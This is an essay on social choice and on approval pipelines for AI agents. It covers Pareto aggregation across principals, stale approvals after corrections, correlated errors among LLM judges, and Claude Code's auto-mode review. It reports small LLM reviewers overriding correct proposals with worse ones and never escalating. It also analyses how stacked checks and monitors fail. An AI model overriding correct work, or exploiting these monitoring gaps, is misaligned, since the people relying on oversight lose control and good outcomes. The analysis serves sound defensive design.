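In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members share the same beliefs. It assumes that each member and the group as a whole maximize expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that this setting presupposes agreement on the probabilities, since everyone faces the same lotteries.

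In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) apply Pareto efficiency to an agent that acts for two principals. The agent's policy specifies what it does after every possible series of observations. If the principals have the same beliefs, any Pareto-efficient policy maximizes the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

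### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch and Russell's main theorem covers principals with different beliefs. After observing o, an efficient agent chooses the action a that maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Here Pⱼ(o) is the probability that principal j gave in advance to those observations, taking the agent's earlier actions as given, and Eⱼ is an expectation based on j's own beliefs. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are

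wⱼ′ = wⱼPⱼ(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)).

If Gita and Hugo start with weights of 0.5 each and the forecast proves right, Gita's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Hugo's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling, these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent gives Gita's team the whole day.

The proof starts from the agent's ability to choose between policies at random, which makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex. Every efficient pair therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the two expectations. Each expectation is an average over the possible series of observations o, weighted by that principal's probabilities, P₁(o) or P₂(o). The sum splits into one term for each series, so the agent maximizes it by maximizing each term. If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

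The formula for the new weights has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence. But the agent also gives priority to Gita's interests, in addition to trusting Gita's predictions more. Critch (2017) describes this as settling a bet in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. In this description, the agent's policy is not yet efficient as long as the agent could settle another bet that both principals want.

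Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed 20% of the time. When the moves always worked, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second principal would have given eight straight successes a probability of about 17%, so the ratio of the weights had moved about sixfold in the first principal's favour. In another run, the first move failed, and the first principal immediately lost all influence because it had believed failure was impossible.

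### Asking the same principals every day

An agent with fixed weights cannot settle such bets. If every hour is worth the same and the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent between all ways of dividing the day, so it has no reason to favour the team that was right. If the weights are unequal, it gives the whole day to the team with the larger weight, whatever happens.

The loss is clearer with the values from Critch and Russell's example of two people sharing a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to each person, and the whole is worth 30. With these values, an equal split of the computing time is worth 20 to each lead, while each expects 27 from the bet. An agent with fixed weights splits the day if both weights are between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise gives it all to the team whose lead has the higher weight. Critch and Russell prove that any fixed-weight policy is worse than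 the bet, in expectation, for at least one of the two people.

In a repeated version, the agent divides each day's computing time between Gita and Hugo. Gita stays 90% sure that each new forecast will be correct, Hugo stays 90% sure that it will be wrong, and each lead's utility adds up over time. Under the efficient policy with equal starting weights, the ratio of Gita's weight to Hugo's is multiplied by nine after each correct forecast and divided by nine after each wrong one. The lead who has been right more often gets the whole day's computing time, and they split it when they have been right equally often.

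For the second day, Gita assigns probability 0.81 to both forecasts having been right and 0.18 to exactly one having been right. Her expected value for that day is therefore 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 = 27.9, and Hugo's is the same. If the agent instead reset the weights every morning and settled only that day's bet, each would expect 27. If it kept the weights equal throughout, each would get 20. Both leads would therefore agree at the outset to let the record of forecasts accumulate.

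If the agent asks for approval after the forecast has proved right, Hugo has no reason to let Gita's team have the whole day. Each lead has a veto and the default is an equal split, so they end up splitting every day. To get the gains, the agent has to ask them to approve the rule before the first forecast, and neither can be allowed to withdraw afterwards.

This is a lot to ask of Hugo's team, which, after five correct forecasts in a row, gets nothing until the numbers of right and wrong forecasts are equal again. Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point of their experiment. On the grid where moves always worked, the second principal's expectations held up until the agent turned towards goal 1 and then fell sharply, which might tempt a real principal to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell leave open how to handle principals who keep some control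 after the agent starts work, as approvers usually do.

Critch lists other gaps. The theorem doesn't establish which starting weights are fair or whether each principal would do better alone. Principals may also misreport their beliefs. And the theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Gita suspected that Hugo had seen better weather data, his eagerness to bet would give her a reason to reconsider.

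### Agreement for opposite reasons

A more basic objection is that the leads' agreement to bet deserves no respect. When half the day is worth 20 to each lead and the whole day is worth 30, an equal split gives them 40 in total and the bet gives them 30, whatever the weather. Both leads know the bet will lose them 10 in total, even though each expects to gain 7 from it.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, gives the example of a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and people. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but each wants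 it because of a prediction that the other rejects.

Mongin argues that a group's judgement needs reasons, which have to come from its members' reasons. If those reasons conflict, the shared conclusion gives an outside observer no grounds to endorse or oppose it. This could happen when an agent asks to open a company's support forum to the public. One approver might want more contact with the public and expect thousands of posts, while the other wants a quiet forum and expects hardly any. Both would approve, and a log that records only their votes would not show that their reasons conflict.

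Gilboa and colleagues give a starker example, in which two men agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each must think his chance of winning is above five-sixths, and they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues would therefore respect unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible results. They show that a group following this rule must take a weighted average of its members' beliefs and, separately, of their utilities. With equal weights on the leads' utilities, such a group would split the computing time.

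The unrestricted principle requires a group to respect every unanimous strict preference. Mongin summarizes a theorem that, under some technical conditions, a group with its own beliefs and values can do this only by taking its beliefs or its values from a single member. The theorem doesn't apply to Critch and Russell's agent, because that agent doesn't separate beliefs from values. It acts as if Gita's interests were the right ones to serve in a world where Gita's predictions are true. Making the group's preferences more flexible doesn't always avoid the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves an impossibility result for a broader class of group preferences, including ones that respond flexibly to individuals' beliefs.

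### Replies to the objection

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why anyone should stop two adults from betting if both want to, know that they disagree and harm nobody else. Duffie also sees no good reason to respect differences in taste while disregarding differences in belief, since an observer cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. For example, Gita would make the same choices if Gita gave the forecast an even chance of being right but valued computing time nine times as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

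This second argument is weaker for approval procedures than for financial markets, because a procedure can include asking approvers for their reasons. The first argument is also weaker when the approvers' job is to predict what an action will do. If their predictions contradict each other, at least one of them is doing that job badly, and it would be worth finding out who before the agent acts.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) take a middle position in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They say one plan dominates another only if everyone prefers it and there is also some single belief, which the participants don't have to hold, under which everyone would still prefer it. The duel and the bet on the forecast both fail this test. A deal between an entrepreneur who is 90% sure that a start-up will succeed and an investor who gives it 30% can pass, because the investor is better able to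 bear the risk and both would want the deal at either probability. The test requires knowing only the participants' utilities, which helps when their beliefs are hard to observe.

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, show that such a test has a drawback. Suppose Ann and Cai think that the oil price will probably rise above $100, and Bill and Djal think that it probably won't. Ann and Bill have steady incomes, while Cai and Djal each face a large loss in one of the two cases. Ann insures Cai, and Bill insures Djal. Each pair shares beliefs, so a regulator should allow both deals, separately or together. But all four people would have exactly the same gains and losses if Ann bet against Bill, and Cai and Djal insured each other. If dropping Cai and Djal's deal shouldn't make Ann and Bill's bet unacceptable, the regulator has to allow the bet on its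 own.

Crès and Tvede prove that a regulator can meet three conditions together only by allowing every mutually agreed trade. The regulator must allow deals between people with the same beliefs, allow such deals side by side, and still allow what remains when an unrelated deal drops out. The no-betting test fails the second condition. Each insurance deal would pass alone but the two together would fail, so an agent could change the verdict by bundling its requests differently. This is a weakness in an approval rule, though a smaller one than endorsing the duel.

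*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that respecting unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities can still commit a group to a choice that all its members would reject if they pooled their private information. Reviewers who share a goal face the same danger.

### Silence and voting thresholds

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) extends the objection to people who have no definite probabilities. In its example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform will be worth 30 to one of them and −70 to the other, and events will determine which. Both consider any probability between 20% and 80% plausible for each case. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, since each would expect to gain from the reform at some plausible probabilities. Yet the average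 value of the reform to the two politicians is −20 whatever happens.

This matters for procedures in which an action goes ahead unless someone objects. If these two were approvers who objected only when sure that blocking was at least as good, neither would object and the action would proceed. Kurata and Nakamura suggest giving weight to such shared doubts only when people agree about which results are better.

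Contradictory beliefs can also affect the choice of a voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group in which supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps welcome a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

Nakada and colleagues instead test a rule against one probability distribution of preferences at a time. Under each distribution considered possible, at least one person must get their way more than half the time. A two-thirds rule for nine approvers fails this test if exactly five of them, chosen at random each time, favour each proposal. Every proposal is then rejected, so each approver gets their way only four times in nine. Under simple majority, each would get their way five times in nine. If the designer can't rule out any distribution, the only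 rules that pass are majority rules, with equal or unequal weights, that can never produce a tie.

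## Reviewers who change the action

The reviewers discussed so far chose between fixed proposals, but many approval systems also let a reviewer rewrite a proposal. In an example on LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* page, a person changes the recipient of an agent's email before it is sent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a "modify" step that can, for example, replace a sensitive identifier with a coded one.

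In a pairwise agenda, an amendment has to beat the original in a vote, whereas here one reviewer's change takes effect without a vote. A reviewer who can make changes can save a proposal they would have to refuse if they could only answer yes or no. But other reviewers may have approved an earlier version, and the new one may be worse.

### An order for 100 units

Suppose an agent wants to order 100 units of a product on a budget of 600. Its records list a price of 5 per unit, but the true price is 8. A price check replaces wrong prices with correct ones. If an order costs more than the budget, a budget check reduces it to the largest quantity that fits. A final check then blocks any order still over budget.

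| Order of the corrections | After the first | After the second | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, then budget | 100 units, costing 800 | 75 units, costing 600 | passes |
| Budget, then price | 100 units, apparently costing 500 | 100 units, costing 800 | blocks |

The agent buys 75 units if the price check goes first and nothing if the budget check goes first, although every check would accept an order for 75 units.

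Whether this is a Pareto failure depends on the preferences of the people the checks serve. If the sales manager who needs the stock and the head of finance who set the budget both prefer 75 units to none, buying nothing is Pareto-dominated. But an order can pass a check even if nobody prefers it. The head of finance might rather keep the 600, in which case buying nothing is efficient.

Without the final check, the agent would buy 100 units for 800. That purchase would exceed the budget, but it would be Pareto-efficient if the sales manager likes it best.

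The final check also misses the opposite mistake. Suppose the recorded price is 8 and the true price is 5. If the budget check runs first, it cuts the order to 75 units because 100 would appear to cost 800. The price check then corrects the price, which lowers the cost to 375, and the order passes. All 100 units would have cost 500. If both managers would rather have 100, the approved order is dominated, but none of the checks detects this.

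### How a correction makes an approval out of date

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, explains such cases by pointing out that an approval applies only to the version of the action that the check judged. Let ρᵢ(a) be the action that results when check i corrects action a, and let Gⱼ(a) be check j's verdict on a. Check i can make check j's verdict out of date if, for some action a that could arise,

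Gⱼ(a) ≠ Gⱼ(ρᵢ(a)).

In the example, 100 units pass the budget check at the recorded price but not at the true price. Correcting the price first works because the budget check depends on the price, but cutting the quantity doesn't change the price per unit.

Besanson tested this with software that combined checks on an agent's authority, its use of resources and the quality of its data. The test used public data on retail orders, with errors added deliberately, and no language models. In one scenario, Besanson set a spending cap for each affected order between its apparent and true values. For example, one order appeared to be worth 31.06 but was worth 40.02, and its cap was 35.54.

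In one run of 10,164 decisions, a check that judged only the uncorrected orders approved 239 that broke their caps once corrected. Rechecking the corrected orders stopped all 239. The check never blocked an order that would have complied once corrected. But Besanson built the scenario to produce wrong approvals, so these counts don't show which error is more common. Besanson also proves that wrong refusals can happen when the true price is lower than the recorded one.

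Besanson also tested whether the order of corrections matters, using 243 cases that combined three values each for the quantity, the recorded price, the true price, the cost budget and a carbon budget. Correcting the price first and applying the budget first gave different results in 86 cases. In one, an agent wanted ten units at a recorded price of 5 and a true price of 10, with a cost budget of 60. Correcting the price first led to a purchase of five units for 50, which also had to fit the carbon budget. Applying the budget first left the purchase at ten units, which cost 100 once the price was corrected.

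In 200 further cases, with values drawn at random from between the original ones, 150 gave different results depending on the order. The rate rose from 35% to 75% only because the test cases changed, so neither figure estimates how often order would matter in a real company.

### Correcting first, then rechecking everything

Besanson's remedy is to finish all corrections before giving a final verdict. The system first corrects the data and recalculates everything that depends on it. If the action is then over budget, the system scales it down and recalculates. Every check then runs on the final version, including the checks that made the corrections, and the strictest verdict stands. In the opening example, this leads to an order for 75 units.

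Besanson proves that any action approved this way satisfies every check when it runs, given seven assumptions:

1. Each check always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same circumstances.
2. The corrections stop after a limited number of steps.
3. Repeating a data correction changes nothing further.
4. Corrected data passes the data check.
5. The system recalculates every value that a correction affects.
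6. Every relevant check judges the final version.
7. Nothing relevant changes between the final check and the action.

In 30 simulation runs, every order that went ahead followed the rules, and the procedure never held up an order that was error-free, authorized and within budget. A language model used as a reviewer could violate the first assumption, because it may give different verdicts on the same action.

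The guarantee covers rule violations, not efficiency. Suppose another check rounds every order up to full boxes of ten. It would turn 75 units into 80, the budget check would cut 80 back to 75, and the two could keep undoing each other's changes forever. If the system stopped them after one round, a final check would block the order whichever correction came last. An order of 70 units would satisfy both checks, since it would fill seven boxes and cost 560. If everyone prefers 70 units to none, blocking the order is a dominated outcome. Besanson leaves the general problem open and notes that with three or more corrections, a later correction can make an earlier one necessary again.

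Corrections can also introduce errors. In Besanson's simulations, the data check replaced bad values with the most recent value it had accepted. Some wrong values were plausible enough to pass, and the check then used them to replace later values. This produced an average of 14.7 bad corrections per run in a simulation of daily orders. Trusting a value only after three consistent readings in a row reduced the average to 0.2.

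### What existing systems do

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, similarly separates corrections from verdicts. According to its *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, all programs that can change a request finish before the programs that only accept or reject it begin. But the correcting programs run in no stable order, so one may overwrite another's change. A correction can also cause a refusal, for example by setting a default processor allocation that exceeds the limit set in the request.

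Under the Kubernetes guidance, operators should ensure that rerunning any correction after the whole set has finished changes nothing. This is stricter than testing each correction alone. For example, one correction may round an order of 75 units up to 80 to fill whole boxes, while another cuts it back to 75 to fit the budget. Repeating either correction alone changes nothing further, but alternating them changes the order every time.

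Claude Code lets users install hooks, small programs that can rewrite an action before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules apply to the rewritten version. But in auto mode, the AI reviewer has judged the version Claude wrote, so Claude Code can deny the rewritten one. Claude can then submit the rewritten version for review. The hook runs again and can still block it, but Claude Code ignores any further rewriting. This prevents an endless exchange and ensures that the reviewer has judged the version that runs. But the hook can't make a second correction, even if one is needed.

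The agent may also need to know about the change. After a person edits an action, LangChain tells the agent that a reviewer replaced the action and that the agent should not repeat the original. LangChain also warns that large edits can lead an agent to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* instead returns the modified version to the agent as if it had been the original.

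### Approvals that expire with time

An approval can become out of date even if no reviewer changes anything. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a job scheduler. They took approvals that were correct when given and judged the same actions again eight simulation steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer correct.

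Their remedy estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to the relevant limit by the average recent change per step. Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, is losing 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by about one percentage point per step. The estimate is then four steps, and the system refuses to act on an approval older than that. This reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. However, as Shraga and colleagues point out, the lower rate doesn't rule out that the method also blocked actions that were still fine.

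Agent software differs in what it rechecks. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), OpenAI's Agents SDK ties an approval to the exact details of an action. The LangChain and OpenHands toolkits do not reread the approval policy or check outside conditions when the action runs.

Rechecking everything can mean asking people the same questions again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording what each approval depends on, so that a change cancels only the approvals it affects. If a user changes the travel date of one of two passengers, the other passenger's approval stands. If the new fare is above the agreed limit, the agent asks only about raising the limit.

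This approach needs care when people have approved a package. Team leads X and Y, from the earlier example, might agree to the module rewrite and the new file format together. If someone then dropped the file format, Y's approval of the rewrite should lapse, because Y accepted an extra hour of work only in return for the new format. But if the two changes were recorded as independent, Y's approval would wrongly remain in force. Besanson recommends rechecking everything when the dependencies are incomplete or can change.

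### A reviewer who can override the agent

Rechecking doesn't help when a reviewer replaces a good action with a worse one that is also allowed. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* measured how often two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, did this when reviewing choices among seven options in two sets of 96 tasks.

In the policy tasks, seven imaginary people each wanted a policy close to their own ideal. A policy was allowed only if it was close enough to one protected person's ideal. The correct choice was the allowed policy with the smallest total weighted distance from all seven ideals. In the portfolio tasks, the correct choice was the most beneficial set of public projects that stayed within a budget and covered enough of a protected group.

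For each task, the models reviewed the correct proposal, one that broke a rule, and one that was allowed but not the best. The experiment then applied two policies to the same reviews. Under broad override, any recommendation the system could read took effect. Under an evidence requirement, a recommendation took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke a rule and that the replacement did not.

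| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals the requirement saved | Best choices it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Policy, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

With broad override, each model changed 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals for the worse. The evidence requirement prevented all of these changes and blocked few improvements. It blocked far more improvements in the portfolio tasks, because the reviewers were much better at finding the best option there. The requirement barely affected how often the reviewers turned a rule-breaking proposal into the correct choice.

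The better rule therefore depends on how often the agent is already right. For Mistral's portfolio reviews, the evidence requirement produces more correct choices only if more than 84/(84 + 39), or 68%, of the allowed proposals are already correct. The threshold is 46% for Qwen's portfolio reviews. In the policy tasks, it is about 7% for Mistral and 2% for Qwen.

The models also wrote their own policy proposals. About 10% of Qwen's allowed proposals and 4% of Mistral's were correct. As those thresholds would predict, Qwen made six more correct choices out of 96 with the requirement and Mistral made two fewer, though a difference of two could easily be chance.

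In a follow-up with 48 of the policy tasks, the reviewer could explicitly keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the decision. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, all 48 that were allowed but not the best, and 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the rule. Neither model ever escalated. Both are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so these rates may not apply to stronger reviewers. But the trade-off will remain, because a rule against changing allowed proposals also prevents reviewers from improving them.

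### When a worse choice is a Pareto failure

A reviewer can make a choice worse without making it Pareto-dominated. In the policy tasks, the correct choice is always Pareto-efficient, because any policy that suited someone better and nobody worse would also be allowed and have a smaller total distance, so it would be the correct choice instead.

A wrong choice can still be Pareto-efficient. If a reviewer's replacement is worse for six people but better for the seventh, it is an error by the task's standard but not a Pareto failure, unless some other option dominates it. The experiment counted only errors, so anywhere from none to all of each model's 85 damaged proposals could be Pareto failures.

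The same applies to missed improvements. When the models wrote their own policy proposals, 68 of Qwen's 74 allowed but imperfect choices were the protected person's favourite, as were 88 of Mistral's 89. Unless that person had tied favourites, any change would have made them worse off, so leaving those choices in place was not a Pareto failure.

The portfolio tasks don't specify what each person prefers. If everyone wants the greatest benefit within the rules, every allowed choice short of the best is dominated. In that case, the evidence requirement caused Pareto failures, because it blocked 49 changes by Qwen and 84 by Mistral that everyone would have welcomed.

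As with the old logs, the answer can also depend on whether we judge by the reviewer's assigned role or by the interests of the people involved.

### Reviewers who ask for a revision

A reviewer can also change an action indirectly, by criticizing it and sending it back. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them without review. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini could revise a rejected answer once using the reviewer's criticism. The reviewers were Gemini itself, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

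| What happened after a rejection | Gemini | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong one | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers in the end, out of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |

If everyone involved wants the right answer, the three damaged answers are clear Pareto failures. The agent had already produced an answer that everyone would have preferred, and the procedure discarded it. The reviewer mistakenly expected the revision to be better. In the terms used for the weather forecast bet, the result is inefficient ex post, even if everyone thought beforehand that the revision was worthwhile.

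When a reviewer replaces one wrong answer with another, the result is an error, but no answer the procedure has produced dominates it, because none of them is right. Keeping the original answer would have prevented the three damaged answers, but it would not have solved the 23 problems where Gemini's self-review replaced one wrong answer with another.

Gemini's self-review caught the most errors, rejecting 41 of the 48 wrong answers, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. Those mistaken rejections did little damage only because Gemini left 15 of the 18 right answers unchanged. The three it changed became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, self-review would have ended with 43 correct answers, fewer than the 52 without review.

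The reviewer gpt-oss-20b rejected only one correct answer, and its gain of 12 correct answers is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from self-review and the difference between the two reviewers' final scores could both be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B changed no answers but still doubled the number of tokens used. Tanveer calls the experiment a pilot because it covers one agent and one type of problem.

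Gemini tended not to revise its answers, which protected 15 right ones but also left nine wrong ones in place after justified rejections. An agent trained to follow its reviewers more closely might fix some of those nine, but with a reviewer this unreliable, it would also lose more right answers.

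## Several yes-or-no checks on one action

Many checks can only approve or block an action, not revise it, and systems often apply several of these checks to the same action. Because reviewers make mistakes, the checks together can produce a dominated outcome even if every reviewer wants the same thing.

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old files and three reviewers check the request. All three want the folder gone if nobody uses it and kept if somebody does, but none of them knows for sure which is true. A false block keeps an unused folder, and a false pass deletes one that somebody needed. Because the reviewers rank the outcomes the same way, either mistake is worse for all three than the correct decision, which makes it Pareto-inefficient in hindsight.

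The procedure may still be efficient ex ante, like the weather bet. If the reviewers can report only "yes" or "no", and no other way of combining their answers would do better on average, they would all choose the same procedure again, even knowing it will sometimes fail.

### One approval or all of them

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an economics paper by Sah and Stiglitz (1985), compares two ways of combining fallible checks. In series, an action goes ahead only if every check approves it, like a proposal that has to pass each level of a bureaucracy. In parallel, one approval is enough, as when an inventor rejected by one firm can try another.

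If two independent checks each approve an action with probability p, the action passes with probability p² in series, where both must approve, and 2p − p² in parallel, where one approval is enough. The parallel probability is higher by 2p(1 − p) whether the action is good or harmful, so parallel checks block fewer good actions and let through more harmful ones than the same checks in series.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), they extended the comparison to n reviewers of whom at least k must approve. The chance of approval is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

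C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n.

Suppose three independent checks each block 5% of good actions and pass 20% of harmful ones. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Approvals needed | Harmful actions that pass | Good actions that pass | False passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
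| All three | 0.8% | 85.7% | 1 | 1,412 |
| Two | 10.4% | 99.3% | 10 | 72 |
| One | 48.8% | 99.99% | 49 | 1 |

The best rule depends on the stakes. Let α be the share of actions that are good, z₁ the value of letting a good one through, and z₂ the harm from letting a harmful one through. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁. Moving from unanimity to majority lets through another 13.5% of the good actions and another 9.6% of the harmful ones, so majority is better if β is below 13.5/9.6, or about 1.41.

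If 1% of actions are harmful, requiring unanimous approval is better than requiring a majority only if a harmful action does more than about 140 times as much harm as a good action does good. Requiring a single approval is better than requiring a majority only if that ratio is below about 2. If the ratio is above about 10,600, it would be better to refuse every action.

Sah and Stiglitz prove that majority rule is best when false blocks and false passes are equally likely for each reviewer and β is 1. Fewer approvals are better if β is below 1 and false passes are the rarer mistake, and more are better if β is above 1 and false blocks are the rarer mistake. In the example, false passes are the more common mistake but β may well be below 1, so their result doesn't determine the best number of approvals and the designer has to calculate it. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational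 architectures*, concludes that purely serial or purely parallel checks are usually not the best arrangement.

Reviews also take time and money. Checks in series can stop at the first refusal, and checks in parallel can stop at the first approval. In the example, most actions are good and pass the first check, so each action needs an average of 2.8 reviews in series but only 1.07 in parallel.

### When the checks make the same mistakes

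These figures assume that one check's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to err on the same action. Language models do not behave like this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, with the majority answer of 100 people as the standard, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

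k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent judges. In two further tests, the best single model beat the panel.

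Other kinds of question give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer.

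Using models from different companies helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that judged other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A model reviewing an agent's actions could likewise approve mistakes it would make itself.

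A simple model shows how correlation affects the three approval rules. In the model, all three checks share a single verdict in 40% of cases and reach their verdicts independently in the rest. Each check's error rates stay the same, and the correlation between any two checks is 0.4, close to Kohli's figure.

| Approvals needed | Harmful actions that pass, independent | Harmful actions that pass, correlated | Good actions that pass, independent | Good actions that pass, correlated |
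|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 8.5% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Two | 10.4% | 14.2% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| One | 48.8% | 37.3% | 99.99% | 98.0% |

Correlation makes every rule behave more like a single check. Unanimity worsens the most, since it now passes ten times as many harmful actions. Adding reviewers could never bring the share of harmful actions that pass under unanimity below 8%, because in 40% of cases the reviewers would still act as a single reviewer, who passes 20% of harmful actions. In this model, correlation doesn't change the stakes at which one of these rules becomes better than another, but it makes the choice between them matter less.

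### Voting as if the others had approved

Reviewers who share a goal can also have reason to vote against their own judgement. If approval must be unanimous, one reviewer's vote changes the result only when all the others approve. A reviewer who suspects that somebody still uses the folder might reason that the vote matters only if two colleagues have found nothing wrong, in which case the suspicion is probably mistaken, and so approve. If everyone reasons this way, real warnings get lost.

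In the earlier example of three independent checks, 1% of actions are harmful, and a harmful action does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good. One particular reviewer warns and the other two find no problem for 4.5% of good actions and 3.2% of harmful ones. Because good actions are 99 times as common as harmful ones, the odds that such an action is fine are about 140 to 1, well above the 20 to 1 beyond which approval is worthwhile.

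However, reviewers can't all ignore their warnings, because then a colleague's approval would no longer be evidence of anything. In equilibrium under unanimity, a reviewer with a warning approves anyway 43% of the time, and the panel passes 15.8% of harmful actions and 91.6% of good ones. A majority vote with honest reviewers does better on both counts, passing 10.4% of harmful actions and 99.3% of good ones. With twelve reviewers, a panel in the unanimity equilibrium would pass 25.7% of harmful actions.

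Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity rule for juries can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants.

In the example, the problem arises only when unanimity is the wrong rule. If the harm from a bad action were more than 140 times the benefit of a good one, a single warning would be reason enough to refuse, and reviewers would have no incentive to suppress it. Under majority rule, honest voting is an equilibrium when the harm is between about 2 and 140 times the benefit, which is also the range in which majority is the best of the three rules.

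The result also depends on the details of the procedure. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either mistrials or communication among jurors, and identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity outperforms every other rule. An approval procedure that sends disagreements to the user has something like a mistrial. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), with groups of three or six people, many participants voted to convict under unanimity despite private evidence of innocence, but the theory fit individual votes better than group verdicts.

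Reviewers can reason like this only if they know about each other and the rule. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by asking each AI reviewer for its own judgement without telling it how many others will check the action.

### The two-stage check in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has two parallel checks. Anthropic launched its auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention.

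In auto mode, rules first let through actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, then judges the remaining actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning. An action goes ahead if either stage clears it.

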